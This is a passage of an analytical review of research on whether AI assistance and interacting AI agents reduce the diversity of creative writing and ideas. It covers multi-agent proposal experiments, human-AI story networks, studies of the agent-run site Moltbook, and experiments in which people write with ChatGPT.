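Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the groups and report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. This figure is the diversity score for 50 proposals on a topic divided by the number of agents, and it fell mostly because the divisor grew. Each session produced one proposal however many agents took part, and the undivided score rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases for 17 of the 20 topics. If it had stayed at 3.09, diversity per agent would still have dropped to 0.44. In these data, adding agents brought little extra diversity, but larger groups did not write more similar proposals.

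Within a session, the spread of ideas widened from round to round even as the discussion settled on a general direction. Chen and colleagues regard this as refinement within the agreed direction, and distinguish it from the loss of diversity across sessions. That distinction is sound, but it means the loss appears between sessions that had no contact with each other, and whose agents were copies of the same model with the same prompts, rather than among agents interacting within a session.

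The paper does not compare the groups with agents that work alone. Its appendices include a prompt for solitary work but no comparable results from it. Even with such results, the comparison would be unfair, because the lone agent is told that its knowledge is limited and asked for a proposal that reflects "narrower perspectives", while agents in groups are promised more comprehensive knowledge.

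In the nearest substitute, the agents write their first contributions without seeing the others' and then discuss them. Among senior researchers, groups with this blind start scored 2.67 per topic, against 3.13 for groups in which everyone saw everything from the beginning, and they scored lower on all 20 topics. Junior groups showed no reliable difference. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that blind writing consistently increases diversity, and they are not what we would expect if reacting to one another narrowed the agents' ideas. The senior groups may have scored lower because a blind start gives the group three independent ideas to merge, which averages them out, whereas in an open discussion the first speaker can take the whole group in an unusual direction.

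With a different model, GPT-5.1, the open arrangement again scored higher than the blind start (2.82 versus 2.53), but a standard discussion scored only 1.66. So the arrangement can matter a lot when the model stays the same. The experiments don't show whether any arrangement is worse than no interaction.

Changing the model matters too. When Chen and colleagues gave the three roles in a group to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the expert groups' score rose by 34% on five topics, while the junior groups' score did not rise. They argue that a shared model can't be the main problem if changing it helps only some groups. But in their larger trial, on all 20 topics, mixed junior groups scored 3.40, against 2.76 for junior groups using only DeepSeek-V3, and were more diverse on 19 of the topics. The groups had the same structure, so the gain came from the models. Mixing them may have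 caused it, or one of the added models may be more varied than DeepSeek-V3. Testing groups made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude would show which explanation is right.

### Stories in a network of people and models

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, compared AI agents with people on the same task. Each network was a 5-by-5 grid and ran for 25 rounds. In each round, the person or AI at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and creatively elaborated on it, and neighbours could choose the new story in the next round. Every network started with the same short story, in which John can't find his front-door key because his cat is playing with it inside the house. One condition had only people, one had only GPT-4o, and one had both. 879 people contributed one story each, and GPT-4o contributed 996.

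The all-AI stories were the most diverse at first, but their diversity then fell by 0.034 on a scale from zero to one. The mixed stories started out about as diverse as the all-human ones, but their diversity rose by 0.098 and finished highest. Averaged over all rounds, diversity was 0.880 for the all-AI stories, 0.860 for the mixed ones and 0.823 for the all-human ones. A separate group of people, who didn't know who had written each story, rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. The all-AI stories averaged 3.57, the all-human ones 2.48 and the mixed ones 2.33, so the mixed stories were more diverse than the all-human ones but were not rated more creative.

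Shiiku and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what people and GPT-4o kept. People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories until the last round. GPT-4o soon dropped them and added new material, but its stories converged on dreams and outer space. In the mixed network, people kept some of what the models introduced, and the models stopped people from retelling the same story.

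If this account is right, the model supplied most of the new material and people supplied the continuity. That would complicate the argument from autonomy, in which people supply the variety and a model threatens it. People working only with other people produced the least varied stories, but this may reflect the task more than human imagination, since keeping the protagonist is a sensible way to elaborate on a story, while replacing him with the cosmos comes close to ignoring the request.

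The measure also scores stories as more diverse when they abandon the original story. Shiiku and colleagues calculated similarity from shared words, giving more weight to words that appear in few stories. Two human stories that both mention John and his keys therefore count as similar even if their plots differ, and two stories about cosmic wonder count as different if they describe it in different words.

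Each condition also seems to rest on a single network, since 25 positions and 25 rounds make 625 contributions, exactly the number of people in the human condition and of GPT-4o calls in the all-AI condition. Contributors copied from their neighbours, so one popular story could shape much of the network, and the 625 stories are far from independent observations. The mixed condition was about 41% human rather than half, as stated, because its 254 people leave 371 contributions for GPT-4o.

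### Would a mixture be more diverse without any interaction?

The high diversity of the mixed network doesn't show that people and models helped each other. Stories about lost keys and stories about the stars differ more from each other than either kind does from its own, so a set with both can be more diverse than a set with only one. Suppose that we take half the stories from the human network and half from the all-AI network, which never had any contact. The average similarity of the combined set is

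s = ¼ s(human, human) + ¼ s(AI, AI) + ½ s(human, AI)

Based on the average diversity scores, the similarity was 0.177 among the human stories and 0.120 among the AI stories. The combined set is therefore more diverse than the AI stories alone if the similarity between a human story and an AI story is below about 0.09. This is plausible because GPT-4o kept few of the original words. Shiiku and colleagues could check this with the stories they already have. Only diversity beyond that of the combined set would be evidence that interaction had an effect.

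Their later work comes closer to isolating such an effect. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports on a larger set of networks, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. Diversity again fell in the all-AI networks, and the mixed ones were the most diverse. People in mixed networks also wrote substantially more varied stories than people who worked only with other people, a difference that simple pooling can't produce. A related conference paper, *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, reports that AI agents, too, kept more of their diversity when they interacted with people.

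These comparisons show that it matters who contributors are grouped with, but they don't explain why. People who rewrite a neighbour's story will produce more varied work if their neighbours' stories are more varied, even if they become no more inventive. The decline in the all-AI networks could come from coupling, a shared source or both. In any network where contributors choose what to copy, some stories are copied several times and others never, so the surviving stories descend from fewer ancestors. But GPT-4o might also drift toward writing about the stars without a network. Separate transmission chains of GPT-4o agents would show how much of the decline requires one. The two all-AI chains described earlier reached the same plot from the same prompt without any contact, which suggests that a shared source can account for much of the decline.

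### Mixing models instead of adding people

If AI agents converge because they run on the same model, using different models should make them converge less. In *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, networks that combined models such as GPT and Claude had part of the benefit of networks that mixed people with AI agents.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had players guess a hidden word. Each guess earned a score for how close its meaning was to the target, and players could also see one another's guesses. Groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 did better than groups of either kind alone. Adding GPT-5.1 to Gemini also helped, but less than adding people did. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the models on their own settled into a single strategy in 99% of rounds, while people explored more widely. The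 AI agents also used a more varied vocabulary when they played alongside people.

In this game people did do the exploring, whereas in the story networks they mainly provided continuity. Across the experiments, people and models behaved differently, and two models from different companies differed less from each other than a person and a model did. This fits the finding that separate models already give similar answers. It also suggests that a person can add diversity to a group without being unusually inventive or resisting the model's influence, as long as the person's habits differ from the models'.

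## Moltbook, a network of AI agents that people steer

Moltbook is a discussion site similar to Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts, comment on them and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded a notice on its home page that humans were "welcome to observe". Thousands of people have set up their own agents on the site and left them running, some for months. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, researchers wrote the agents' instructions and ended the runs after a limited number of rounds.

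Each agent has a human owner, who runs it with a free program called OpenClaw. The owner chooses the language model, can describe the agent's personality in one file and its rules in another, and may give it documents to read. After that, the agent mostly works unsupervised. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that every 30 minutes the agent downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook and follows them, reading recent posts and sometimes writing something. The agents therefore react to one another, as in the all-AI networks, but people can still steer them. If the argument from autonomy is right, agents should grow more alike as they interact, and owners who keep giving them direction should slow this down.

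However, the agents share instructions as well as models. They all download instructions to "be the friend who shows up". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) documents that agents whose owners write no personality file keep OpenClaw's default, which includes the line "You're becoming someone". So thousands of agents might muse about their identity even if none had read another's post.

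People can also pose as agents. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers found only about 17,000 owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and that nobody could verify who had written a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the posts that made the site famous, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting.

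### Narrower agents, but hardly closer to one another

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, assembled 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents wrote between January and June 2026. They analysed the 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule and had written at least ten texts. Using embeddings, they calculated three distances for each agent in each week:

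- Variety within an agent's output is the average distance between any two of its own texts.
- Distance from other agents is the average distance from each of its texts to the five most similar texts by other agents that week.
- Distance from human writing is the same calculation with posts and comments from Reddit that month.

For scale, two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart.

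| Average distance | Agents | Reddit users | Weekly change over an agent's first four weeks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the author's own texts | 0.49 | 0.79 | -0.0130 (-0.0151 to -0.0108) |
| To the nearest texts by others on the same site | 0.32 | 0.50 | -0.0024 (-0.0034 to -0.0014) |
| To the nearest texts on Reddit | 0.47 | 0.43 | +0.0009 (+0.0002 to +0.0015) |

The two lower figures for Reddit users differ only because the last row searches a larger pool of texts, which contains closer matches.

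Lai and colleagues describe the pattern as semantic collapse, a progressive narrowing of what AI systems write. Between an agent's first week and its fourth, the variety of its output fell by about 0.04, or 8%, while its distance from other agents fell by only about 0.007, or 2%. When the researchers compared older and younger agents within the same week, the narrowing was nearly as strong, but the interval for convergence between agents included zero. The growing distance from Reddit did not depend on an agent's age, so it may reflect changes on either site over the same months.

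The trends also rest on far fewer than 30,076 agents, because the median agent was active for only one week. The changes in the table come from 1,793 agents. Among the 2,612 agents with at least four usable weeks, 65% became less varied, but only 45% moved closer to other agents. More moved significantly away (14%) than significantly closer (8%). The paper's abstract describes output as growing "more similar across them over weeks", but its appendix summarizes the results better by stating that convergence is not the majority pattern.

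An agent can narrow its range of topics without reducing collective diversity. If one agent settles on slug biology and another on bond markets, each repeats itself more, but the two may differ from each other as much as before.

The gap between agents and Reddit users is much larger than any of these changes. It was already there in the agents' first week, so weeks of mutual influence can't have produced most of it. The agents' shared models and instructions are a likelier cause. But the gap doesn't measure homogenisation, because the Reddit users wrote in more than 34,000 communities about all kinds of subjects, and Lai and colleagues did not match them to the agents by topic or amount of text. A proper human-only baseline would be what the agents' owners would have posted themselves.

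### Influence or sorting

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested coupling more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which studied the site's first weeks. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20. The later posts were no closer to it than a comparison with random posts from the same day would predict. Agents also did not drift toward the site-wide average. The test would miss a brief influence, such as one confined to the comment itself. *MoltNet* (2026), however, found that hostile posts early in a thread made conflict in later replies more likely. It also reports that, as agents interacted, they strayed further from their declared personalities and converged on the norms of their communities.

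Communities can become more uniform even if no agent changes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 of Moltbook's topical forums. Posts grew significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight, while random posts from across the forums became slightly less similar. Agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they had chosen (a similarity of 0.47) more than another forum picked at random (0.34), and agents that fitted in remained active a little longer. Anyone who measured only how alike a community's members had become would mistake this sorting for adaptation.

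*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about the site as a whole. It compared Moltbook up to the end of July with Reddit in 2008, when Reddit users had just become able to create communities. Moltbook's communities were more alike, with an average distance between two communities of 0.615, compared with 0.662 on Reddit, and the gap between the sites widened over time. *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, by contrast, found that the vocabularies of Moltbook's forums grew further apart. Both results may be correct, because the studies cover different periods and the first used embeddings of post titles while the second counted words in whole posts.

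Using a different measure of distance can also reverse the result. Suppose ten agents write about different aspects of one subject, then split into two tight groups that write about very different subjects. Each agent is now closer to its nearest neighbours, which is the distance that Lai and colleagues measure, but two agents picked at random are farther apart on average.

None of these studies found that agents make one another much more alike over weeks. This weakens the central contrast in the argument from autonomy, in which coupling between agents is the main threat to diversity.

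### How much of the owner reaches the agent

People can keep such a network diverse only if their differences show in what their agents write. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the writing of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter/X. They scored both on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. On 37 of them, owners with higher scores tended to have agents with higher scores. The correlations were small, with a median of 0.067 and a maximum of 0.174. Noise may partly explain why, since the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner, and even one person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15. The resemblance also appeared among agents without a public description. When the researchers removed the 20% of agents whose timing looked most human, 32 of the 37 correlations remained.

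Luo and colleagues conclude that such platforms preserve the variety of their users instead of producing homogeneous text. Correlations between agents and their owners can't establish that, because they don't measure how widely each group's scores are spread. If every agent's cheerfulness score were 0.4 plus a tenth of its owner's, the correlation would be perfect, but the agents' scores would be spread only a tenth as widely as the owners'. In the data, agents' political scores were about half as spread out as their owners' (standard deviations of 0.068 and 0.143), while their scores for positive or negative sentiment were nearly twice as spread out (0.412 and 0.223). This comparison isn't conclusive, because agents' posts were much longer than tweets and length affects such scores, but it does show that an agent can resemble its owner while the population of agents becomes either more or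 less varied.

### What the owners of varied agents did

Lai and colleagues ranked the agents each week by how varied their output was and how much it differed from other agents' output. By median rank, 3,818 agents (12.7%) were in the top fifth on both measures. The researchers call these agents novel, but they compared only texts from the same week, so the rankings measure diversity rather than novelty.

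These agents ranked high, but there is little evidence that they resisted narrowing better than others. Of the 365 observed for at least four weeks, 81% showed no significant decline in rank on either measure. About the same share of all agents observed that long showed no significant decline in the distances themselves.

The researchers interviewed 11 agent owners, some with highly ranked agents and some with more typical ones, to find out what they did. Owners of agents with varied output tended to value novelty for its own sake. One hoped his agent might "come up with an original thought". By contrast, an owner whose agent ranked low said he didn't much care what it wrote as long as other agents approved of it and nobody flagged it as spam.

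Owners also gave their agents different material. The owner who hoped for an original thought had long conversations with his agent about books and personal experience, which he described as giving it "a library card". Its output was among the most varied on the site, but only slightly more distinctive than the typical agent's. The most distinctive agents had owners with more unusual material, such as an artist who supplied theology, an invented religion and slug biology. Broad reading seems to help an agent avoid repeating itself, but to stand out from other agents it needs material that their owners don't supply.

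Some owners also revised this material when their agents' output became repetitive. One had focused his agent on the cost of food, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened its scope to finance. Owners of less varied agents noticed repetition too, but cared less about it.

The researchers then surveyed 53 owners whose agents were all more distinctive than the median. Among the 35 whose agents also had above-median variety, 69% said they judged their agent partly on originality, compared with 39% of the other 18 (p = .046). Among owners who had changed their agent's setup, 39% of the higher-variety group had last changed its model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the other group. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they intervened (69% and 61% made changes at least weekly), but with so few people, a sizeable difference could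 have gone undetected.

The survey supports the interview findings about what owners valued, but it gives much weaker support to those about what owners supplied. It did not record how unusual their material was, and it asked about changes to information sources and model settings in the same question. A better model could make an agent more varied even if the owner's experience contributed nothing. Lai and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and among roughly 30 questions, a few differences of this size would arise by chance.

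### Why the owners may not be the cause

The researchers chose agents for their measured variety and then asked the owners to explain it. Owners may come to value originality because their agents happen to write interesting things. Several invitations told the owner that his agent stood out, which could have prompted him to talk about novelty. All 11 interviewees were men, eight of them with technical backgrounds, and only 19% of the owners invited to the survey gave usable answers. An agent with a narrow task will write less varied posts whatever its owner values, and some owners may have written posts themselves.

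Distance from Reddit is the hardest measure to interpret. Owners whose agents' writing was further from human writing more often described Moltbook as a new world to explore. Their agents may have written more about being an agent, a subject that few people on Reddit discuss from experience. Topic, genre and length all affect the distance, so a large distance doesn't show that an agent went beyond human ideas.

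The possible benefit to other agents is just as uncertain. Within a community, each additional percentage point of novel agents in a week was associated with 0.34% more variety in the other agents' posts. A typical community's share of novel agents moved between 2.5% and 6.0%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.2% in variety. Novel agents received more replies, so they had some opportunity to influence others. But the interval excluded zero in only two of the six versions of the analysis, and a lively topic could have made everyone's posts more varied. The "other agents" also included everyone outside the 30,076, however varied their writing, so a community that attracted interesting agents of both kinds would show the same association without any influence between them.

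### An experiment on owners' input

Wilson and colleagues came closest to an experiment by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varying the personality file, the model or the rules. With the model unchanged, average text length ranged from 9 to 261 words depending on the personality, so an owner's configuration can alter what an agent writes. But each condition had only one agent, and the researchers did not measure how varied the texts were in meaning.

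A fuller experiment would recruit several hundred owners, give their agents the same model and schedule, and randomly assign the owners to three groups. The first group would leave their agents alone, the second would add material each week from their own reading, work or lives, and the third would add the same amount from a common reading list. If only fresh text matters, both kinds of material should make each agent's output more varied. If differences between people matter, only the personal material should make the agents differ more from one another.

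Half of the owners who add material could revise it when warned that the output has become less varied, and the other half could revise it equally often on fixed dates. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of responding to repetition from the effect of intervening often. Another group of agents that can't read other agents' posts would show the effect of interaction, and posts written by the owners themselves would provide a human-only baseline. The researchers would need to record every draft to confirm that agents wrote the other posts. To test whether other agents benefit, they would have to randomise whole communities, because agents in one group would otherwise read posts from another.

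## Experiments in which many people use the same model

Other researchers have run experiments in which people do the writing and all get help from the same model. On Moltbook, by contrast, agents do the writing, and each owner chooses the model and instructions.

### Short stories with ideas from GPT-4

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment that much of the later work extends or disputes. It asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these writers, 95 worked without AI, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. They requested ideas by clicking a button, which sent the model the same request every time for a given topic. They could read the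 ideas but not copy and paste them. About 88% of those who had the button used it at least once.

Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to one idea raised the ratings for novelty by 5.4% and for usefulness by 3.7%, and access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Usefulness meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. The gains went mostly to writers who had done poorly on a short verbal creativity test, which involved naming ten words as different from one another as possible. Writers who had done well gained almost nothing.

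Doshi and Hauser measured diversity by comparing the embedding of each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. The score is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100, so a higher score means less diversity. Stories written without AI scored 89.96 on average. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Chance would rarely produce differences of this size, but it is hard to tell from the numbers alone whether they matter.

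Doshi and Hauser note that the unaided stories' similarity scores spanned 8.10 points, so an increase of 0.87 is 10.7% of that range. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, misread this as a 10.7% rise in similarity. Similarity rose by about 1%. Neither percentage is a good guide to the size of the effect. The 1% is measured against a high baseline, since short adventure stories all have similar embeddings to begin with, and the 10.7% relies on a range set by the two most extreme stories.

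Two other measures are more helpful. The published standard errors imply that the unaided stories' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the assisted stories were closer to the middle of their group by roughly half a standard deviation. We can also convert the scores into mean pairwise distance. In a large set of about equally similar stories, the similarity between one story and the average of the rest is roughly the square root of the similarity between two stories. On that basis, the similarity between two stories rose from about 0.81 (0.90 squared) to 0.825, and the distance between them fell by about 8% with one idea and 7% with five.

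The extra ideas did little to restore variety, although writers who could request up to five asked for only 2.55 on average. Aided stories also scored more than 4 points higher for similarity to the idea their writer had received than unaided stories did for similarity to a randomly chosen idea on the same topic.

The writers could not choose what to ask the model, and Doshi and Hauser point out that customised requests or a longer exchange might have larger effects on creativity. But the writers typed every sentence of their stories themselves. If creative autonomy depends on who makes the last edit, they had it, and their stories still became more alike.

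### Varied lists that resemble one another

Brainstorming experiments had a similar outcome. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed data from earlier experiments by Lee and Chung, who had rated how creative each idea was but had not examined how much the ideas differed. The toy made from a brick and a fan comes from these data. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, only 6% of ideas were unique among people who used ChatGPT, compared with 100% among those who did not. Across five experiments, ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because the task left so little room for variety that people without AI also gave similar answers.

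Each participant in these experiments submitted a single idea, so we can't tell from the results whether ChatGPT narrows each person's thinking or leads people who each think broadly to the same ideas. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, could separate the two because they asked each person for many ideas. Their 33 participants had eight minutes for each of four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT for two of the tasks and, for the other two, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with suggestions such as "Turn it upside down".

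People's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards (a distance of 0.24 against 0.28, p = .038). But the distance between each person's ideas and that person's own average was about the same with ChatGPT as with the cards (0.65 and 0.66, p = .35). People also had about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT, and their ideas covered 27% more categories.

An extreme case shows how both results can hold. Suppose that ChatGPT gives a hundred people the same list of ten very different ideas, and they all copy it. Every list is varied, but the hundred lists contain only ten ideas between them. If we measure spread by squared distances and everyone lists the same number of ideas, then

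total spread = average spread within a person's list + spread between people's averages

If the first part stays the same and the total falls, the second part, the difference between people, must have fallen. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT reduces diversity by suggesting similar ideas to different users, not by causing fixation, in which someone can't get past an early idea.

This is a problem for the argument from autonomy. People can notice when their own list becomes repetitive and add something different, but they can't see what everyone else is writing. They may therefore keep complete control of their work and still have no way of knowing that thousands of others have made the same choices. The participants had a fair amount of control. Twenty-three wrote down their own ideas before consulting ChatGPT, and only one pasted in a whole reply without editing it. Those who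 began with their own ideas did not end up with more distinctive ones than those who went straight to the chatbot, although the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

The evidence for the pattern itself is also fairly weak. The narrowing of the group was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not test whether it was larger than the change within individuals. The group and individual distances do not seem to be on the same scale, since an idea normally lies closer to its own author's average than to everyone's. The number of ideas that only one person had did not differ reliably between the tools.

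The cards are also not a human-only baseline. Eno and Schmidt designed them to push people in unexpected directions, so part of the gap may come from the cards making ideas more varied. The experiment is better evidence about how a group's ideas can become less varied while each member's do not than about how much ChatGPT reduces diversity.

### What the pooled estimates say

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, using a model that allows for similarity among results from the same study. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a loss of diversity of 0.334 standard deviations, much smaller than the 0.86 that Holzner and colleagues calculated in an earlier, smaller analysis. The effect remained significant in all sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not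 explain it.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.334 means the average assisted work is more typical of its group than about 63% of unassisted works are of theirs. With an effect of 0.86, the figure would be about 81%.

Several things can explain the gap between the estimates. The earlier one was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.33. Holzner and colleagues also report that about 94% of the variation among their six results came from real differences between the comparisons rather than chance, so the average describes none of them very well. One result was an outlier, and without it the loss drops to 0.66.

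Two of the six comparisons, both from Doshi and Hauser, are not independent because they use the same human-only group. One of the four studies apparently did not involve collaboration. Holzner and colleagues' table lists it among studies that compared people with models, not among those that tested the creativity of people who worked with models. Machine-written stories tend to be much more alike than human ones, so including such a comparison would inflate the estimate.

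An effect of one standard deviation can represent different amounts of change in different studies. Some researchers score each work by its distance from the average of its group, while others score each pair of works. Distances from a group average vary less than scores for single pairs, so the same change amounts to more standard deviations under the first method.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that De Rooij and Biskjaer also compared the effect across four types of task: open-ended tests such as listing uses for a paperclip, idea generation for a defined problem such as improving public transport, writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest for defined problems, and they found no strong evidence of differences among the other three. A defined problem probably has a few obvious good answers that a model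 will offer to everyone. If the constraints are tight enough, however, people without AI will also find only those few answers, which may be what happened in the one exception among the brainstorming experiments. We might therefore expect diversity to fall most in moderately constrained tasks, where a model favours one answer but people working without it would still give varied ones.

The benefit to individuals may have been underestimated at first. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, puts the gain in creativity from working with AI at 0.54 standard deviations, twice the figure from Holzner and colleagues, though with signs of possible publication bias. Early estimates suggested a small gain in creativity and a large loss of diversity, and later ones suggest something closer to the reverse. But the loss can't be subtracted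 from the gain, because the gain is measured in readers' ratings and the loss in distance between texts.

These estimates also describe groups in which nearly everyone had the model. Suppose that a share *a* of a population uses it, and that assisted works are no closer to unassisted works than unassisted works are to one another. Two works drawn at random are both assisted with probability *a*², so

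loss in the population = *a*² × loss when everyone uses the model

If a third of writers use the model, the loss of diversity is a ninth of what it would be if all of them did, so the 8% fall in distance between stories would shrink to less than 1%. If 90% use it, the fall would be 6.5%. The effect may therefore be too small to notice when few writers use the model, and then grow faster than the number of users.

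### AI ideas in a chain of human ideas

In one large experiment, AI ideas made a group's ideas more diverse. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before giving an idea, each participant read and ranked six examples. In the control condition, all six came from earlier participants in the same condition. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Each new idea became an example for the next participants in a transmission chain, and the researchers started a new chain after 20 ideas.

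Ashkinaze and colleagues found that ideas were more diverse when many of the examples came from ChatGPT than when none did. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse, and ranges from -1 to 1. It was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not. With only a few AI examples, the difference was 0.11 without labels and undetectable with them. The individual ideas did not become more creative in any condition.

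Doshi and Hauser compared people who read AI ideas with people who read nothing, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who read a mix of AI and human ideas with people who read only human ones. In the human-only group, ideas became more alike as the chains went on. On a scale from 0 to 100, the distance between them fell by 0.39 points with each step, or about 7 points over a whole chain. With many AI examples, the slope was 0.53 or 0.57 points higher, so the distance grew by less than 0.2 points per step. Most of the advantage of AI examples therefore came from preventing a decline.

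Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people in the control condition converged on one another's ideas and that the AI examples partly reset the process. That may be right, but copying within a chain may not fully explain the convergence. Each chain supplied only one idea at each step, so the distances at a given step seem to be between ideas from different chains, and people in one chain never saw ideas from another. If people only copied earlier ideas in their own chain, the chains should drift apart. Perhaps people in all the chains gradually replaced the starting examples with the same popular uses for a tyre, much as separate copies of a model return to the same metaphors.

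The results of the two experiments are compatible. People who work alone may produce the most varied ideas, people who read only other people's ideas the least varied, and people who read a mixture of human and AI ideas something in between. Or people who read the mixture may produce the most varied ideas of all. A group that saw no examples would have shown which is true. Without that group, the experiment with mixed ideas is good evidence that AI ideas can add variety when people already influence one another, such as in a team meeting, but it doesn't show how AI ideas affect people who would otherwise have worked alone.

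How people came across the AI ideas may also matter. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their set-up passive exposure. The participants had not asked for help, and they saw the AI ideas among other suggestions. Someone who asks a chatbot for an idea gets an answer to their exact task, with no other suggestions beside it.

### Ten personas instead of one prompt

Wan and Kalman kept the design of the story experiment but changed how the AI's story ideas were generated. They argue that Doshi and Hauser in effect gave every writer the same collaborator, because every request for a given topic had the same wording. To vary the collaborator, they had a model invent ten personas with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, and then had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each persona. All 300 plots were about adventures on other planets. For comparison, they also ran Doshi and Hauser's request for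 that topic 30 times. Then 97 people wrote stories with access to no plots, one plot or up to five plots, drawn at random from the 300.

| | Doshi and Hauser | Wan and Kalman |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ideas | One fixed request per topic | Ten personas |
| Average similarity of two ideas | 91.0 (in Wan and Kalman's rerun) | 83.4 |
| Change in stories' similarity with one idea | +0.87 | -0.49 (p = .30) |
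| Change in stories' similarity with up to five ideas | +0.72 | -0.36 (p = .46) |

The convergence disappeared, but with about 32 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish that AI had no effect, as Wan and Kalman acknowledge. It can still rule out an effect as large as the original one. In the one-idea condition, the two experiments' results differ by 1.36 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the five-idea condition, the evidence for a difference is borderline.

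Wan and Kalman also found some evidence that one plot made stories more diverse than those written without AI. The difference was significant in an analysis of all pairs of stories (p = .019), but not in a more cautious analysis with one score per story (p = .10 for any difference among the three groups). It is therefore safer to conclude that the plots did not detectably reduce diversity than that they increased it.

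Stories written with access to five plots also varied less in how typical they were, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation was 1.35, compared with 2.38 for people without AI. This group wrote fewer very ordinary stories and fewer very odd ones.

The variety of the plots probably made the difference, but the personas were not the only change. Wan and Kalman's plots came from GPT-4o, whereas Doshi and Hauser and the rerun of their request used GPT-4. Wan and Kalman also told the model to write 31 plots at a time, which discourages repetition, and raised the randomness setting after early runs produced near-duplicates. Adding a third group of writers to the experiment, who received plots from the fixed request, would have isolated the effect of varied ideas. Readers also didn't rate the new stories, so we don't know whether plots the model writes as a persona, such as a Caribbean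 comedy fan, improve a story as much as its usual plots do.

Wan and Kalman suggest that the loss of diversity comes from uniform deployment rather than a limit of the technology. How reassuring this is depends on what people do when they write their own requests. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, 31 of the 36 people originally recruited pasted the task's wording straight into ChatGPT. Meincke and colleagues also noticed that participants in the brainstorming experiments often used similar prompts. So the fixed request may imitate ordinary use reasonably well. Most of the 36 later refined their requests, but the ideas of those who tried creative prompts were no less alike than those of people who pasted in the task.

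The rerun also suggests roughly how closely writers followed the model's ideas. Two ideas from the fixed request had a similarity of 91. Two stories by people who had access to one such idea had a similarity of about 82.5, and two unaided stories about 81. Access to an idea therefore moved the stories roughly 15% of the way from the similarity of unaided stories to that of the model's ideas. The true share may be larger, because the stories covered three topics and the rerun only one. Even so, the writers supplied most of the variety in their stories, as the argument from autonomy would predict, but not enough to cancel out the effect of a shared source.

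Together, these experiments suggest that collective diversity falls when many people receive similar suggestions and share no other influence that the suggestions could disrupt. Diversity may not fall when the suggestions are as varied as what people would have written without them, or when they disrupt a process by which people's work was already becoming more alike. Researchers have also tried to protect diversity by changing which part of the work the model does, or by rewarding people for originality.

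### From varied texts to varied perspectives

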